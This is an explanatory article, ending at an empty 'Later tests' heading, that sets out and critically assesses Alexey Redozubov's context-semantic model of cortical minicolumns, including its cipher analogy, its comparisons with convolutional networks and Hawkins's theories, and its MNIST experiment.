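# Alexey Redozubov's context-semantic model of cortical minicolumns

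## Minicolumns and the problem the model is meant to solve

The context-semantic model is Russian AI researcher Alexey Redozubov's theory of how the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, processes information. He holds that each cortical minicolumn, a vertical cylinder of about a hundred nerve cells, re-describes incoming information by its own rule and compares the result with memory. In his model, the meaning of the information is the re-description that comes closest to something already in memory.

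Redozubov offers the theory as a plan for building machines as well as an account of the brain. The goal is strong AI, or artificial general intelligence, a system that can work on any kind of problem, roughly as a person can. In *Brain, meaning and the end of the world*, Redozubov explains that beating everyone at Go or StarCraft doesn't count, since a program can be far better than people in one area and still lack that generality. Redozubov argues that it would be odd not to copy the brain, because nobody knows of a better instrument for handling varied information. That is a fair reason to study the brain, but it doesn't establish which of the brain's many features an engineer should copy. Redozubov is in effect betting that the minicolumn is the one that matters.

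### Redozubov's publications

The written record is short and rather scattered. It starts with Redozubov's 2014 preprint, *Pattern-wave model of brain. Mechanisms of information processing, memory organization*. In 2016 he published "Logic of consciousness", a series of articles on the Russian technology site Habr, and he has also given video lectures under that title.

Two 2017 publications presented the model in a more academic form. "Holographic Memory", a chapter in a Springer volume on the physics of the mind and brain disorders, describes the cortex as a space of possible interpretations and proposes biological mechanisms for it. The title refers to the claim that every minicolumn holds a complete copy of the memory of its part of the cortex, much as each fragment of a hologram contains the whole picture. Morzhakov and Redozubov (2017), in *An Artificial Neural Network Architecture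 Based on Context Transformations in Cortical Minicolumns*, built a small software version of the model and tested it on images of handwritten digits.

The fullest statement of the theory of meaning is "The Meaning of Things as a Concept in a Strong AI Architecture", an eleven-page paper that Redozubov wrote with Dmitry Klepikov for AGI 2020, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Both men listed TrueBrainComputing in Moscow as their affiliation. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment. For support from modelling, Redozubov and Klepikov cite programs on Redozubov's website. Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, has a presentation of the same work and lists Redozubov's profession as "Mathematic Neurophysiologist AI researcher and developer".

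*Brain, meaning and the end of the world* is undated, but it mentions the language model GPT-3, so it dates from 2020 or later. In it, Redozubov returns to the context-semantic model and announces further research that he predicts many people will consider insane. He calls the accompanying video a provocation and says he isn't trying to prove anything with it.

### What a minicolumn is

The cortex is a sheet a few millimetres thick. Its neurons connect densely with those above and below them, and much more sparsely with those to the side. A minicolumn is a vertical cylinder of about a hundred of these densely connected neurons. It is about 50 micrometres across, a little narrower than a typical human hair, so some four hundred fit under each square millimetre of surface.

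A cortical zone is an area of cortex that handles one kind of information, such as the first stage of vision. Redozubov and Klepikov estimate that a zone contains about a million minicolumns. That many would take up a patch of cortex five centimetres on a side, so the estimate is best read as applying to a large zone.

The idea that these strands work as units goes back to the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In 1957 he reported that cells along the path of an electrode driven straight down through a cat's cortex tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. An electrode driven in at a slant passed from one type of cell to another. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found a similar arrangement in the visual cortex, where cells in one column respond best to edges at one angle and cells in nearby columns tend to respond best to similar angles.

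The word "column" is used for both minicolumns and the larger macrocolumns, which often causes confusion. Redozubov's model concerns minicolumns. *On Function of the Cortical Column and Its Significance for Machine Learning* (Mikhailov and Karavay, 2024) describes a usage in which the neurons of a minicolumn respond together to one specific feature, while the neurons of a macrocolumn collectively cover the whole range of values, such as every angle an edge can have.

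Mountcastle went on to propose that the column is the basic unit with which the cortex processes information. This hypothesis is appealing partly because the cortex is nearly uniform across its surface. If the tissue that handles sound is built much like the tissue that handles sight, both may carry out the same operation on different inputs. Morzhakov and Redozubov argue from this uniformity. They criticize engineers for using one kind of network for images and another for sequences such as speech, and they conclude that a single principle should cover images, video, audio, language and the control of movement.

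The inference is only suggestive, because similar wiring can support different computations, just as identical computer chips can run different programs. Even if a common operation exists, the anatomy doesn't show what it is, and Mikhailov and Karavay note that neuroscientists still disagree about what a column does.

Most people who take columns seriously treat them as detectors, so that a minicolumn in the visual cortex signals the presence of an edge at a certain angle. Redozubov keeps Mountcastle's unit, the minicolumn, but proposes that it first transforms its input and only then checks for something familiar.

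### One object, countless images

A cup on a table rarely casts the same image on the retina twice. The image shifts when the viewer steps to the left, grows when they step forward, and rotates when they tilt their head. Each change activates a different set of receptor cells. Two views of the cup may well have fewer active cells in common than a view of the cup and a view of a jug in the same spot. People still recognize the cup, usually without noticing any difficulty.

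The model is meant to solve the problem of generalization, which is how a system that has encountered an object in some forms can recognize it in new ones. Redozubov and Klepikov trace this problem to Frank Rosenblatt, who created the perceptron, an early neural network. They treat the question of what things mean as a stronger form of the same problem.

To take modest hypothetical numbers, if a flat shape can appear at 100 horizontal positions, 100 vertical positions, 20 sizes and 36 angles, it can produce 7.2 million different images, even without changes in lighting or objects blocking the view. Ten thousand shapes would produce 72 billion. Eighty years contain about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person who saw a new image every second from birth would see only a small fraction of them in that time. This kind of growth, in which a few independent sources of variety multiply until nobody could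 list the results or learn them one at a time, is called combinatorial explosion.

Redozubov and Klepikov make the same complaint about neural networks. They write that a lifetime would be too short to train a human brain by the methods used for a network, yet people learn quickly. The complaint is somewhat overstated. A network doesn't have to be trained on all 72 billion images, because a trained network also responds sensibly to images that lie between its training examples. People also bring years of continuous visual experience to learning a new letter or face, which a count of examples leaves out. Still, learning each object afresh in each of its forms is wasteful, and the waste grows with every new source of variety.

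In their 2020 paper, Redozubov and Klepikov also relate the difficulty to the distinction Greek philosophers drew between a thing's external signs and its essence. They observe that if the essence could be stated in the same words as the signs, a long enough list of signs would leave nothing to explain. The combinatorial explosion rules out such a list, and shortening it risks losing a detail that matters. Their example is the letter Q, which differs from O only by a small tail. A system that drops minor details to keep its descriptions manageable will sooner or later drop the tail. They add that in ordinary life nobody knows in advance which detail will be decisive.

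They also attribute much of the explosion to working with continuous quantities. If a position can take any value, the number of combinations is infinite. If the brain works with discrete descriptions, closer to words than to measurements, the number becomes finite. This is true, but it helps less than they suggest, because a finite number can still be unmanageably large. A grid of 28 by 28 dots, each either black or white, has about 10 to the power 236 possible states. Any real relief has to come from not learning every combination separately.

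The same problem arises in hearing and language as in vision. Different speakers pronounce a word at different pitches and speeds, and a sentence can mean different things on different occasions. Morzhakov and Redozubov think humor depends on these differences in meaning, because a joke works by an unexpected change of context.

### What convolution builds in

Engineers found a very good way to handle one source of variety, position, decades ago. A convolutional neural network, long the standard design for recognizing images, stores a detector once and applies it across the whole image.

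The detector is a small grid of numbers called weights, say five by five. The network lays this grid over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. A high total means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the grid along by one pixel and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. With x for the image and w for the weights, the score at position (i, j) is

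y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

where the sum runs over all the cells (a, b) of the small grid. (Real networks add a constant and pass the result through a further simple function, which changes nothing here.) The weights w carry no reference to i or j, and that is the whole trick. If the object moves ten pixels to the right, the same high score turns up ten pixels to the right. A later step, max-pooling, can then keep the highest score in a region and discard the place where it occurred.

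A five-by-five grid fits in 576 positions on an image of 28 by 28 pixels, so separate detectors for every position would need 14,400 weights, while one shared detector needs 25. More importantly, each separate detector would need its own training examples, so a network that had learned a pattern in the top left corner would have to learn it again in the bottom right.

Using the same weights at every position doesn't help a convolutional network recognize rotated patterns. For example, a three-by-three detector for vertical bars might have weights of 1 down the middle column and minus one half in the columns on either side. A vertical bar three pixels long and one pixel wide scores 3, wherever it is in the image. If the bar is turned on its side, the score at its centre is minus one half, plus 1, minus one half, which is zero, the same as for a blank area. The usual remedy is to train the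 network on rotated copies of the pictures, so that it learns more detectors for the rotated forms. Morzhakov and Redozubov's main criticism of convolutional networks is that, without examples of a particular object in different rotations, we can't predict how the network will describe that object when it turns. They make a similar criticism of recurrent networks, which process sequences by applying the same weights at each moment. Such a network can handle a pattern that arrives later than usual, but they argue that it can't recognize the same process running at half speed unless the training data included it.

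The network doesn't have to learn to handle changes in position because its designers built that ability in. They knew that objects keep their identity when they move and how movement in the world changes an image on a grid of pixels, and they wrote both facts into the network before training. Training sets the values in the detector, but the designers decide to use the same detector everywhere. Redozubov and Klepikov ask how we know that this rule can be applied across the image, and they answer that it follows from the properties of the world.

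Morzhakov and Redozubov then reinterpret convolution, a step they admit may not seem important. Convolution can be described as moving the detector to the object or as moving the object to the detector. In the second description, one slides the image until the patch at (i, j) lies where the stored pattern is, then compares the two. The arithmetic is identical, but the memory stays fixed and only the input is transformed to account for position. Sliding is then one transformation among many, and the same fixed memory can also serve for rotation, enlargement or a change of tempo. Morzhakov and Redozubov accordingly call position and time "contexts too", alongside orientation, size, frequency, tempo and shape. In Redozubov's vocabulary, a context is a rule for transforming the input, and each minicolumn holds one.

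In the earlier example, a system that learns objects and transformations separately has to learn ten thousand shapes and 7.2 million transformations, instead of 72 billion pairings of the two. But the different kinds of transformation still multiply together, and 7.2 million is several times the number of minicolumns that Redozubov and Klepikov allow for a zone. A cortex that worked this way would need coarser steps than the example assumes, or would have to divide the work among several zones.

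It would also need a source for the rules. An engineer can write down what rotation does to a picture, and other researchers had already built networks that straighten an image before recognizing it. The Spatial Transformer Network, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2015, learns during training how far to shift or turn a given picture. The designer still supplies the formula for shifting and turning, which has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the settings make small, calculable changes in the result. Morzhakov and Redozubov object that such formulas may not be available for discrete data.

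Language is a hard case because no one has a formula for how a remark's meaning changes when the speaker turns out to be joking, whereas geometry has one for how a picture changes when it is rotated by thirty degrees. Redozubov therefore asks whether a brain could work out its own rules of transformation for any kind of information by observing how that information changes. For vision, he and Klepikov think the eye's small movements provide the necessary data, because they present the same scene twice in quick succession, slightly displaced.

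## Context, interpretation and meaning

In *The Meaning of Things as a Concept in a Strong AI Architecture*, Redozubov and Klepikov describe how a zone of cortex that has already learned its rules handles new information. They start from the claim that incoming information, such as a phrase or an image, has no meaning of its own. In their account, the brain finds a meaning for it by describing it in other terms, and each such description is called an interpretation.

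### From input to meaning

The input, I, goes to every minicolumn in the zone at once. Minicolumn number N applies its own rule, Context_N, and produces the interpretation I'_N:

I'_N = Context_N(I)

A zone with a million minicolumns produces a million interpretations of the same input, most of them presumably nonsense. Each minicolumn compares its interpretation with its own copy of the zone's memory and responds if the memory contains something similar. The interpretation that matches a memory is the meaning of the input.

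The zone also identifies which rule produced the match. Morzhakov and Redozubov propose that it sends both results to the next level, so a visual zone would signal both the cup and its tilt. They assume that neighboring minicolumns hold similar rules. A minicolumn with the rule for a 25-degree tilt would therefore respond fairly well to a cup tilted by 30 degrees, so the zone passes on only the local peaks of activity.

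Sometimes several contexts match, which Redozubov and Klepikov accept because the same information often has more than one meaning. In their model, when the brain needs a single answer, it chooses one at random, with better fits more likely to be chosen. They don't give the exact weighting, but in the simplest version, the probability of choosing interpretation N would be ρ_N, its fit with memory, divided by the sum of all the ρ values. If two interpretations had fits of 0.9 and 0.3, the first would be chosen three times out of four.

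*Formalization of the meaning. Part 1* develops the idea by attaching a context to each concept, a point of view that changes how the world is described. To detect sarcasm, for example, a system would re-describe a remark as if it were sarcastic, and conclude that it was if the result made sense. The system wouldn't need a list of the outward signs of sarcasm, and no good list exists.

### The comparison with Enigma

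Redozubov and Klepikov compare this process to the breaking of Enigma, the cipher machine that German forces used in the Second World War. Enigma replaced each letter of a message with another, and the machine's setting determined which. An intercepted message looked like noise until someone tried the right setting. Each setting corresponds to a context. In their account, every processor that tried a setting had to check whether the expected words had appeared, so it needed its own memory of those words. They say every minicolumn has a memory for the same reason.

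Alan Turing's codebreaking machine, the bombe, actually searched for settings that didn't contradict a guessed phrase, rather than deciphering whole messages and looking for German words. The codebreakers chose a phrase that the message probably contained, often something from a weather report. People then checked whether the surviving settings produced readable German. The comparison still holds in outline, because the codebreakers used their expectations about the text to decide which settings to keep.

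A more awkward difference is that the German operator had chosen one setting, which was correct whether or not anyone in Britain found it. Readable German was evidence of that choice. A tilted cup also has a real angle, but it is less clear what makes one interpretation of a remark correct. Redozubov and Klepikov describe comparison with memory as the only way to find the correct interpretation, but they also define meaning as an interpretation that is close to memory. A close match can be wrong if closeness is only evidence of meaning, but if closeness is all there is to meaning, someone who mishears a song lyric as a familiar phrase has found what the lyric means.

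Morzhakov and Redozubov explain delusions in much the same way, as the result of our ability to find a context in which they make sense. This suggests a modest reading of the theory, in which it describes what information means to a particular brain at a particular moment, but not whether the brain is right or has understood what a speaker intended. I think this is the most defensible reading, but it covers less than the word "meaning" usually does.

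### A cipher example

A much simpler cipher shows how the scheme works. The contexts are the 26 ways to shift every letter by the same number of places along the alphabet, from 0 to 25, with A following Z. The memory is a list of everyday English words.

Suppose the input is IFMMP. One minicolumn leaves the letters unchanged, and another moves each letter forward one place in the alphabet to get JGNNQ. Neither result matches a word in memory. A third minicolumn moves each letter back one place and gets HELLO, which is in memory, so it responds. No other minicolumn finds a match. IFMMP therefore means HELLO in the context of moving back one letter.

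CHEER is harder to interpret because it is a word as it stands and becomes JOLLY when every letter moves forward seven places. Two minicolumns respond with a perfect fit, so a draw weighted by fit is equally likely to choose either. A human reader would look at the rest of the message instead. If the message is CHEER UP, the same shift gives JOLLY BW, so only the unshifted reading makes sense. The random draw therefore matters less when the system takes in more of the message at once.

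Now suppose that any consistent substitution of letters counts as a context, provided that it never turns two different letters into the same one. There are about 4 × 10^26 such substitutions. One turns IFMMP into HELLO, but others turn it into JOLLY or BELLY, because all three words have a double letter in third and fourth place and no other repeats, just as IFMMP does. All three match perfectly, so the quality of the match can't be used to choose between them. If the substitutions didn't have to be consistent, IFMMP could mean any word in memory.

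Redozubov can reply that no brain holds every possible rule. In his model, contexts come from experience, and a zone can't have more contexts than minicolumns. A system that had only seen letters shifted along the alphabet would never try the substitution that produces BELLY. I think this reply works, but it makes much of what the definition attributed to memory depend on the choice of rules. A brain with badly chosen rules would find wrong interpretations that matched its memory very well.

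How many rules are too many? Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much text it takes to identify the key to a cipher. Choosing among K equally likely rules takes log₂ K bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. English is so predictable that each letter of ordinary text supplies about 3.2 bits towards ruling out wrong keys. The number of letters needed is therefore roughly

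log₂ K / 3.2

This comes to about 2 letters for the 26 shifts, 28 for all the substitutions, and only 6 or 7 for a million rules. These are averages for running text, so a short word such as CHEER can easily be an exception. The estimate also assumes that wrong rules produce gibberish, which isn't true of neighboring minicolumns with similar rules. Even so, it is encouraging for Redozubov, because a million contexts needn't make the choice hopelessly ambiguous if the input is reasonably rich and memory rejects most nonsense.

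### How close is close enough?

HELLO matched a stored word exactly, but most of what reaches the brain won't, so the model needs a measure of closeness. Redozubov and Klepikov give no formula for one, and under this theory the choice of measure can change the meaning a system assigns. Compared letter by letter, FORM is closer to FOAM, which differs from it in one position, than to FROM, which differs in two. If order doesn't count, FORM is closer to FROM, because the two words have the same letters.

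To measure closeness, the 2017 program represented each interpretation as 32 numbers and scored them with a set of weights, as a convolutional network scores a patch of an image. For each pattern, it kept the highest score among its 405 contexts. Morzhakov and Redozubov obtained the weights by training the program to name handwritten digits. Closeness therefore meant whatever similarity helped to tell the ten digits apart, and it depended partly on the labels people had given the training images. Morzhakov and Redozubov mention that a system could store samples instead, but they didn't do so here.

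Their program also keeps the highest score however low it is, so even a scribble gets a best interpretation. In the 2020 scheme, a minicolumn responds only when it finds a match, which requires a threshold as well as a score. Setting the threshold brings back the problem of O and Q, because a generous one will accept a Q as an O with a stray mark, while a strict one will reject a carelessly drawn O. Redozubov and Klepikov's comparison with memory therefore has to treat some differences as unimportant, just as the neural networks they criticize do.

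### New information and first memories

A theory of meaning has to explain how the arrangement of a sentence's parts contributes to its meaning, and the 2020 paper has no rule for this. Most people have never read "The dentist hid the trombone in the freezer" but understand it immediately, so memory doesn't have to contain something close to the whole sentence. The model could match the parts separately, since Redozubov and Klepikov say that the brain stores descriptions made of concepts rather than finished images. However, this would not distinguish the sentence from "The trombone hid the dentist in the freezer", which has the same parts but a different meaning.

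If the information is wholly new, no minicolumn responds, so by the definition it has no meaning for that brain. This seems right for a speech in a language the listener doesn't know. But the definition comes close to treating recognition as understanding. The listener can store the sounds of the speech and recognize them the next time, which would make the second hearing meaningful merely because there had been a first. The same would be true of a burst of static played twice.

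The problem is worse for a newborn, whose memory contains little or nothing to match. If the earliest memories have no meaning when the brain stores them, it is hard to see how later information could acquire meaning by resembling them. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a similar difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up unknown characters leads only to more unknown characters. Similarly, the cipher system can turn IFMMP into HELLO without understanding that HELLO is a greeting.

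Redozubov could say that some memories matter to the brain from the start because they came with something like food, warmth or pain. He and Klepikov don't make this argument in their 2020 paper, but their account of behavior includes a component that evaluates situations as good or bad. This seems the natural place to look for an answer.

### Choosing an action

The same arrangement of minicolumns can also be used to select actions. Each context is then a model of one possible action, and its rule predicts how that action would change the current situation, which Redozubov and Klepikov call S. Minicolumn N applies its Model_N to S and obtains S'_N, a description of the situation its action would produce. A critic, a component that has learned from experience to evaluate situations, compares S'_N with memory and gives it a score, V_N. The brain then carries out the action with the highest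 score.

Someone facing a cup of very hot coffee might lift it by the handle, grab it around the middle or leave it alone. The models for these actions predict a drink, burnt fingers and no change, respectively. If the critic scores these outcomes at 8, −5 and 0, the person reaches for the handle. Redozubov and Klepikov add that the brain can also choose at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, which would let it occasionally try a lower-scoring one and discover something.

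Redozubov and Klepikov's reason for this design is again the number of combinations. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take, and this becomes difficult when there are many situations, each with many possible actions. In their design, the brain only has to predict and evaluate, not store the right response to every situation. They take the critic from adaptive critics, existing control methods in which one part of the system learns to estimate how well things will go from a given situation. They extend the scheme to thought, which they regard as the same kind of act, except that it changes the brain's picture of the world instead of moving a muscle.

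Choosing an action is less like recognition than the paper suggests. The brain interprets an image by finding the interpretation most similar to something in memory, but it should choose an action by how desirable the expected outcome is, and a familiar outcome, such as burnt fingers, may be a bad one. The critic therefore needs to know which remembered situations were good, and the paper doesn't explain where those values originally come from.

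Most plans also require looking more than one step ahead. With a thousand possible actions at each step, there are 10^15 five-step sequences. A critic that could judge the long-term prospects of every situation would remove the need to search them, but then most of the intelligence would be in the critic, which is the part the paper explains least.

In discussing random choice, Redozubov and Klepikov also cite a 2020 study by Ji-An Li and colleagues, which they say confirms that quantum mechanics plays a role in the brain's decisions. The study used mathematics from quantum theory to model people's choices, which doesn't show that quantum effects in the brain produced them. The scheme doesn't need such effects, since any source of randomness would do.

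### How Jeff Hawkins uses minicolumns and context

Redozubov and Klepikov say that their model resembles Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, but that minicolumns play an entirely different role in the two. The word "context" also has a different meaning in Hawkins's theory, where it refers to what came before.

A network that has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY can predict the letter after C only if it has kept track of whether the sequence began with A or X. Hierarchical Temporal Memory represents a letter by which minicolumns are active and the letters before it by which cells fire within them, so C activates the same minicolumns in both sequences but different cells.

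In *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hawkins (2017) explained how a cell could do this. A typical pyramidal neuron, the most common kind of neuron in the cortex, receives thousands of connections from other cells, but fewer than a tenth of them can make it fire. Hawkins proposes that most of the rest are used for prediction. When about fifteen of them become active close together, they raise the cell's voltage without making it fire. If the expected input then arrives, the prepared cell fires slightly sooner than its neighbors and suppresses them.

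This process does not turn C into anything else. In Redozubov's model, C would reach every minicolumn, and one might turn it into B while another turned it into J. His minicolumns represent ways of changing the input, whereas those in Hierarchical Temporal Memory represent features of the input.

Hawkins's later theory, the Thousand Brains Theory, looks more like Redozubov's because it also gives each unit of cortex a great deal of knowledge. Its unit is larger, however. In his 2017 talk, Hawkins described a column as perhaps a millimetre square, which is enough for some four hundred minicolumns. Each column receives sensory input and a signal for where on the object that input comes from, and it learns a model of the whole object as the sensor moves. In an example from *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025), a column receives input from a fingertip and learns an object's three-dimensional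 shape as the finger moves over its edges and surfaces. Many columns, including ones that serve different senses, learn models of the same object.

In Hawkins's theory, when several fingers touch a cup, their columns receive different information, and connections between them help them agree on what the object is. Hawkins's followers call this voting. If ten columns agree on "cup", the conclusion is more reliable. Redozubov's minicolumns all receive the same information and interpret it differently, so those that respond are normally competitors. If ten of them find ten different words in a cipher, the message becomes more ambiguous.

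Hawkins's programme is still active. In January 2025, Numenta announced that the Thousand Brains Project would become an independent nonprofit, with Viviane Clay, seven full-time employees, and Hawkins as an adviser and board member. Its software, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty recognizes complex three-dimensional objects and infers their poses (positions and orientations). It tracks thousands of hypotheses and transforms the features it senses according to the inferred pose. This is close to Redozubov's idea of trying many transformations of the same input, although Monty doesn't assign each one to its own minicolumn.

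In the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025) video, Hawkins reviewed the principles behind the work, including learning through movement and learning continuously, and set goals of building a platform and adding capabilities during 2026. The project's *2026/04* (2026) review reports a working prototype in the physics simulator MuJoCo and progress on compositional modelling, the modelling of objects made up of other objects. Monty shows that a machine can recognize objects by combining movement with structured models, but it is weaker evidence about the cortex because *Thousand-Brains Systems* explicitly puts performance on difficult objects ahead of detailed biological realism.

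## Learning the rules and recognizing unfamiliar forms

The matching scheme works only as well as the rules the minicolumns hold. Redozubov and Klepikov think a brain can learn these rules by observing how information changes, and can then recognize things in forms it has never encountered. Researchers published tests of parts of this idea in 2017, 2024 and 2026, all using small pictures.

### Learning from eye movements

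Even when a person stares at one point, their eyes make tiny jumps called microsaccades. Larger jumps, called saccades, move the gaze from one thing to another. A microsaccade is so quick that the brain receives practically the same image twice, in slightly different positions. According to Redozubov and Klepikov, the brain also has information about how the eye moved, because the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, issues a signal that encodes the movement. Each jump therefore provides an image from before it, an image from after it, and a label for the change. From enough pairs with the same label, the brain could learn what that movement does to any image.

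They don't give a procedure for this, but Khurtin and Prasad (2024), in *A Contextual Model for Visual Information Processing*, wrote a program with a very simple one. It receives pairs of black-and-white pictures, one shifted and one in its original position. For each lit pixel in the shifted picture, any lit pixel in the original could be its counterpart, so the program lists them all as candidates. When another pair arrives with the same shift, the program crosses off every candidate that isn't lit in the new original. For pixel p, the remaining candidates after n pairs are

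C(p) = I'₁ ∩ I'₂ ∩ … ∩ I'ₙ

where each I' is the set of lit pixels in one original, and only pairs in which p is lit in the shifted picture count.

The list shrinks quickly. Suppose each picture has 4,096 pixels, a fifth of them lit at random. A wrong candidate has a one in five chance of staying on the list after each comparison, so after six useful pairs only about 0.26 wrong candidates remain on average (4,096/5⁶). Real pictures would need more pairs, because neighboring pixels tend to be lit together.

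Rucci et al. (2025) criticize the "camera model" of vision, in which the retina receives a flash-like imprint of the scene when the eye lands after a saccade. They point out that saccades take time and that the image moves over the retina both before and after the landing. The brain could still learn how images change from this continuous movement, but it would have to compare streams of signals rather than two snapshots.

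Eye movements can shift an image a long way, but they can roll it by only a few degrees and can't enlarge it. For larger rotations and changes of size, the brain would need other movements, such as tilting the head, walking towards a cup or turning it in the hand.

### From shifts to other changes

Redozubov and Klepikov extend the idea from eye movements to any phenomenon that changes information, including sound. This extension would make the model a general theory, but eye movements are an unusually favorable case. A child who hears "Lovely weather" during a downpour doesn't also hear a literal version of the remark, and there is no obvious counterpart of the superior colliculus to signal that the difference is sarcasm.

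In Redozubov's formal version of the model, as Khurtin and Prasad present it, the learner can do without the signal. A message is a set of concepts, and a rule replaces some concepts with others. The learner stores messages with their correct interpretations, then groups the pairs whose replacements are consistent, and each group becomes a context.

In the earlier cipher, for example, a learner might store IFMMP with HELLO and ECV with CAT. The coded words IFMMP and ECV have no letters in common, so the learner could put both pairs in one group, even though HELLO comes from moving each letter back one place and CAT from moving each letter back two. A later pair in which E stands for D would expose the mistake. With enough pairs the grouping could work, but the learner would still need a source of correct interpretations. Khurtin and Prasad also tell their program which transformation each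 pair shows.

Replacing one concept at a time is also a severe restriction, because a useful rule for language would have to take the surrounding words into account. A sarcasm rule that replaces "great" with "terrible" would work for "great weather", but it would also wrongly change "great-aunt" to "terrible aunt".

### Seen once, recognized in every context

After the brain learns the rules, it needs to store a new object only once. If someone sees an unfamiliar cup upright and later sees it lying at an angle, the minicolumn whose rule undoes that tilt produces an upright cup, which matches the memory. Redozubov and Klepikov claim that the brain can use this process to recognize a phenomenon in a context where it has never seen it.

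This works if the rule does the same thing to every object. A shift does, because where a pixel moves doesn't depend on what the picture shows. But turning a cup around may reveal a handle that was hidden, and no rule can recover it from the first view alone. A curling cat and a folding umbrella change shape differently, so practice with one helps little with the other.

People are much worse at recognizing faces upside down than upright. In 1969 the psychologist Robert Yin found that inverting pictures harmed recognition of faces more than recognition of houses and other objects. Morzhakov and Redozubov mention the inverted face as an illusion that arises from geometric contexts. But if the brain had one general rule for a half-turn, upside-down faces should cause no special trouble. Redozubov could answer that the zone that handles faces rarely receives inverted ones and so never learns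 that rule. This is plausible, but then different zones may have to learn the same rotation separately, which reduces the saving from a general rule.

### O, Q and discrete descriptions

A neural network usually describes its input with a fixed-length list of numbers. Redozubov and Klepikov object that someone has to choose the length, and that shortening the list means keeping only the main features, which can lose details such as the tail of a Q. They would rather keep the whole description and change the point of view.

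The objection is strong when a system compresses information before anyone knows how it will be used. It is weaker against a network that learns to tell letters apart, because training penalizes the network for calling a Q an O, which pushes it to preserve the Q's tail. Such a network can still lose a detail that never mattered in training but matters later.

Redozubov and Klepikov also want the descriptions to be discrete. They assert that even V1, the first area of the cortex to process most visual signals, works with semantic information rather than analog signals, and that each zone has its own language. They value discreteness mainly because it makes the number of combinations finite. A better argument is that discreteness makes rules easy to learn. If the input consists of separate symbols, a program can learn a rule without a formula, by filling in a lookup table as it crosses off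 candidates. The method can apply to words, where a small numerical change makes no sense.

Khurtin and Prasad (2026), in *Validation of Contextual Model Principles through Rotated Images Interpretation*, used this advantage when they moved from black-and-white pictures to greyscale ones. Their program groups 256 shades of grey into 52. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, this cuts the possible combinations of position and shade from about 200,000 to about 41,000, so each context needs far fewer rules. But the method loses precision because a square grid can't turn by 45 degrees without some pixels falling between the squares. This caused many of the errors in both of Khurtin and Prasad's studies.

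### The 2017 test on handwritten digits

Morzhakov and Redozubov tested their program on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels.

They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image. Theirs reduced 784 pixels to 32 numbers, with an average squared error of 0.011. A version that used convolution had an error of 0.006, but they excluded it to keep the experiment pure. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.011 over 784 pixels adds up to about 8.6, as much as getting eight or nine pixels completely wrong. Those pixels could easily be the whole tail of a Q. So the program's first step was the kind of compression that Redozubov and Klepikov later warned about.

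For the contexts, Morzhakov and Redozubov then combined 9 translations, 9 scales and 5 rotations to make 405 transformations, and trained a small network for each one. Each network learned to convert the code of an image into the code of the transformed image. They tested the networks on a triangle, which was not in the training set, and decoded the results into pictures. The networks moved, resized and turned the triangle too. This suggests that they had learned something about the transformations themselves, but the test used only one simple shape, and Morzhakov and Redozubov judged the results by eye.

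They then froze the encoder and the 405 networks and trained the part that recognizes digits. This part applied the same detectors to all 405 codes and kept the score of each detector's best match. A final layer used these scores to choose a digit. The results on the 10,000 test images were as follows:

| Program | Labelled training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual model | 1,000 | 96.0% |
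| Convolutional network | 1,000 | 95.3% |
| Convolutional network with augmented data | 1,000, plus transformed copies | 96.2% |
| Contextual model | 60,000 | 99.1% |

Morzhakov and Redozubov recognize that the network with augmented data is the fairest comparison, because their own program had also learned from transformed images. The network made about 380 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, and their program made about 400. This is effectively a tie, since the sampling error of an accuracy near 96% is about 0.2 percentage points with that many images. They fairly claim only comparable performance.

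Their 0.7-point lead over the plain convolutional network is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of test images. But they report only one result for each program, using the first 1,000 training images, so the lead might change with different training images or starting weights. They describe the 99.1% from the full training set as worse than convolutional networks achieve, and suspect the imprecise encoder was responsible.

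The figure of 1,000 images may also understate how much data the contextual model used. Morzhakov and Redozubov don't state how many images they used to train the encoder. If they used all 60,000 without the labels, their program was trained on far more handwriting than the convolutional network was, and the experiment would show that it can learn from few labels, not from few images.

The experiment doesn't test the boldest parts of the theory. Morzhakov and Redozubov chose the transformations themselves, so the program didn't discover any. They trained its networks by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, although they think the real process should be closer to remembering. The test digits had the same ordinary orientations as the training digits. They write that "one shot learning" becomes possible, but a thousand images is about a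 hundred examples of each digit.

### Spatial transformers and capsule networks

The Spatial Transformer Network estimates a single correction for each picture and applies it. The contextual model instead tries every correction it has stored, which takes more computation but avoids errors from a bad initial estimate. Khurtin and Prasad criticize spatial transformers for handling only the transformations they were trained on. The contextual model has the same limitation, since it can't undo a mirror reflection unless one of its contexts holds the rule for it.

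Capsule networks, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton developed in a 2017 paper, are closer to Redozubov's model. A capsule is a group of neurons that produces a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length indicates how likely a certain object or part is to be present, and its direction encodes properties such as position and size. Capsules for parts predict the position and angle of the whole. If a nose and a mouth both imply a face in the same place at the same angle, the capsule for the face responds strongly.

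Morzhakov and Redozubov say that capsules, unlike minicolumns, have no memory of how geometric transformations work in different contexts. They also suggest combining the two designs by letting an object itself be a context. A minicolumn for the digit 3 would then encode the handwriting style, using the same code as the minicolumns for other digits.

Capsule networks have a clear advantage when a scene contains several objects. The contextual programs transform the whole picture at once, so a rule that straightens a tilted jug also tilts the upright cup beside it. Khurtin and Prasad acknowledge that their model can't yet recognize separate objects.

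### Later tests

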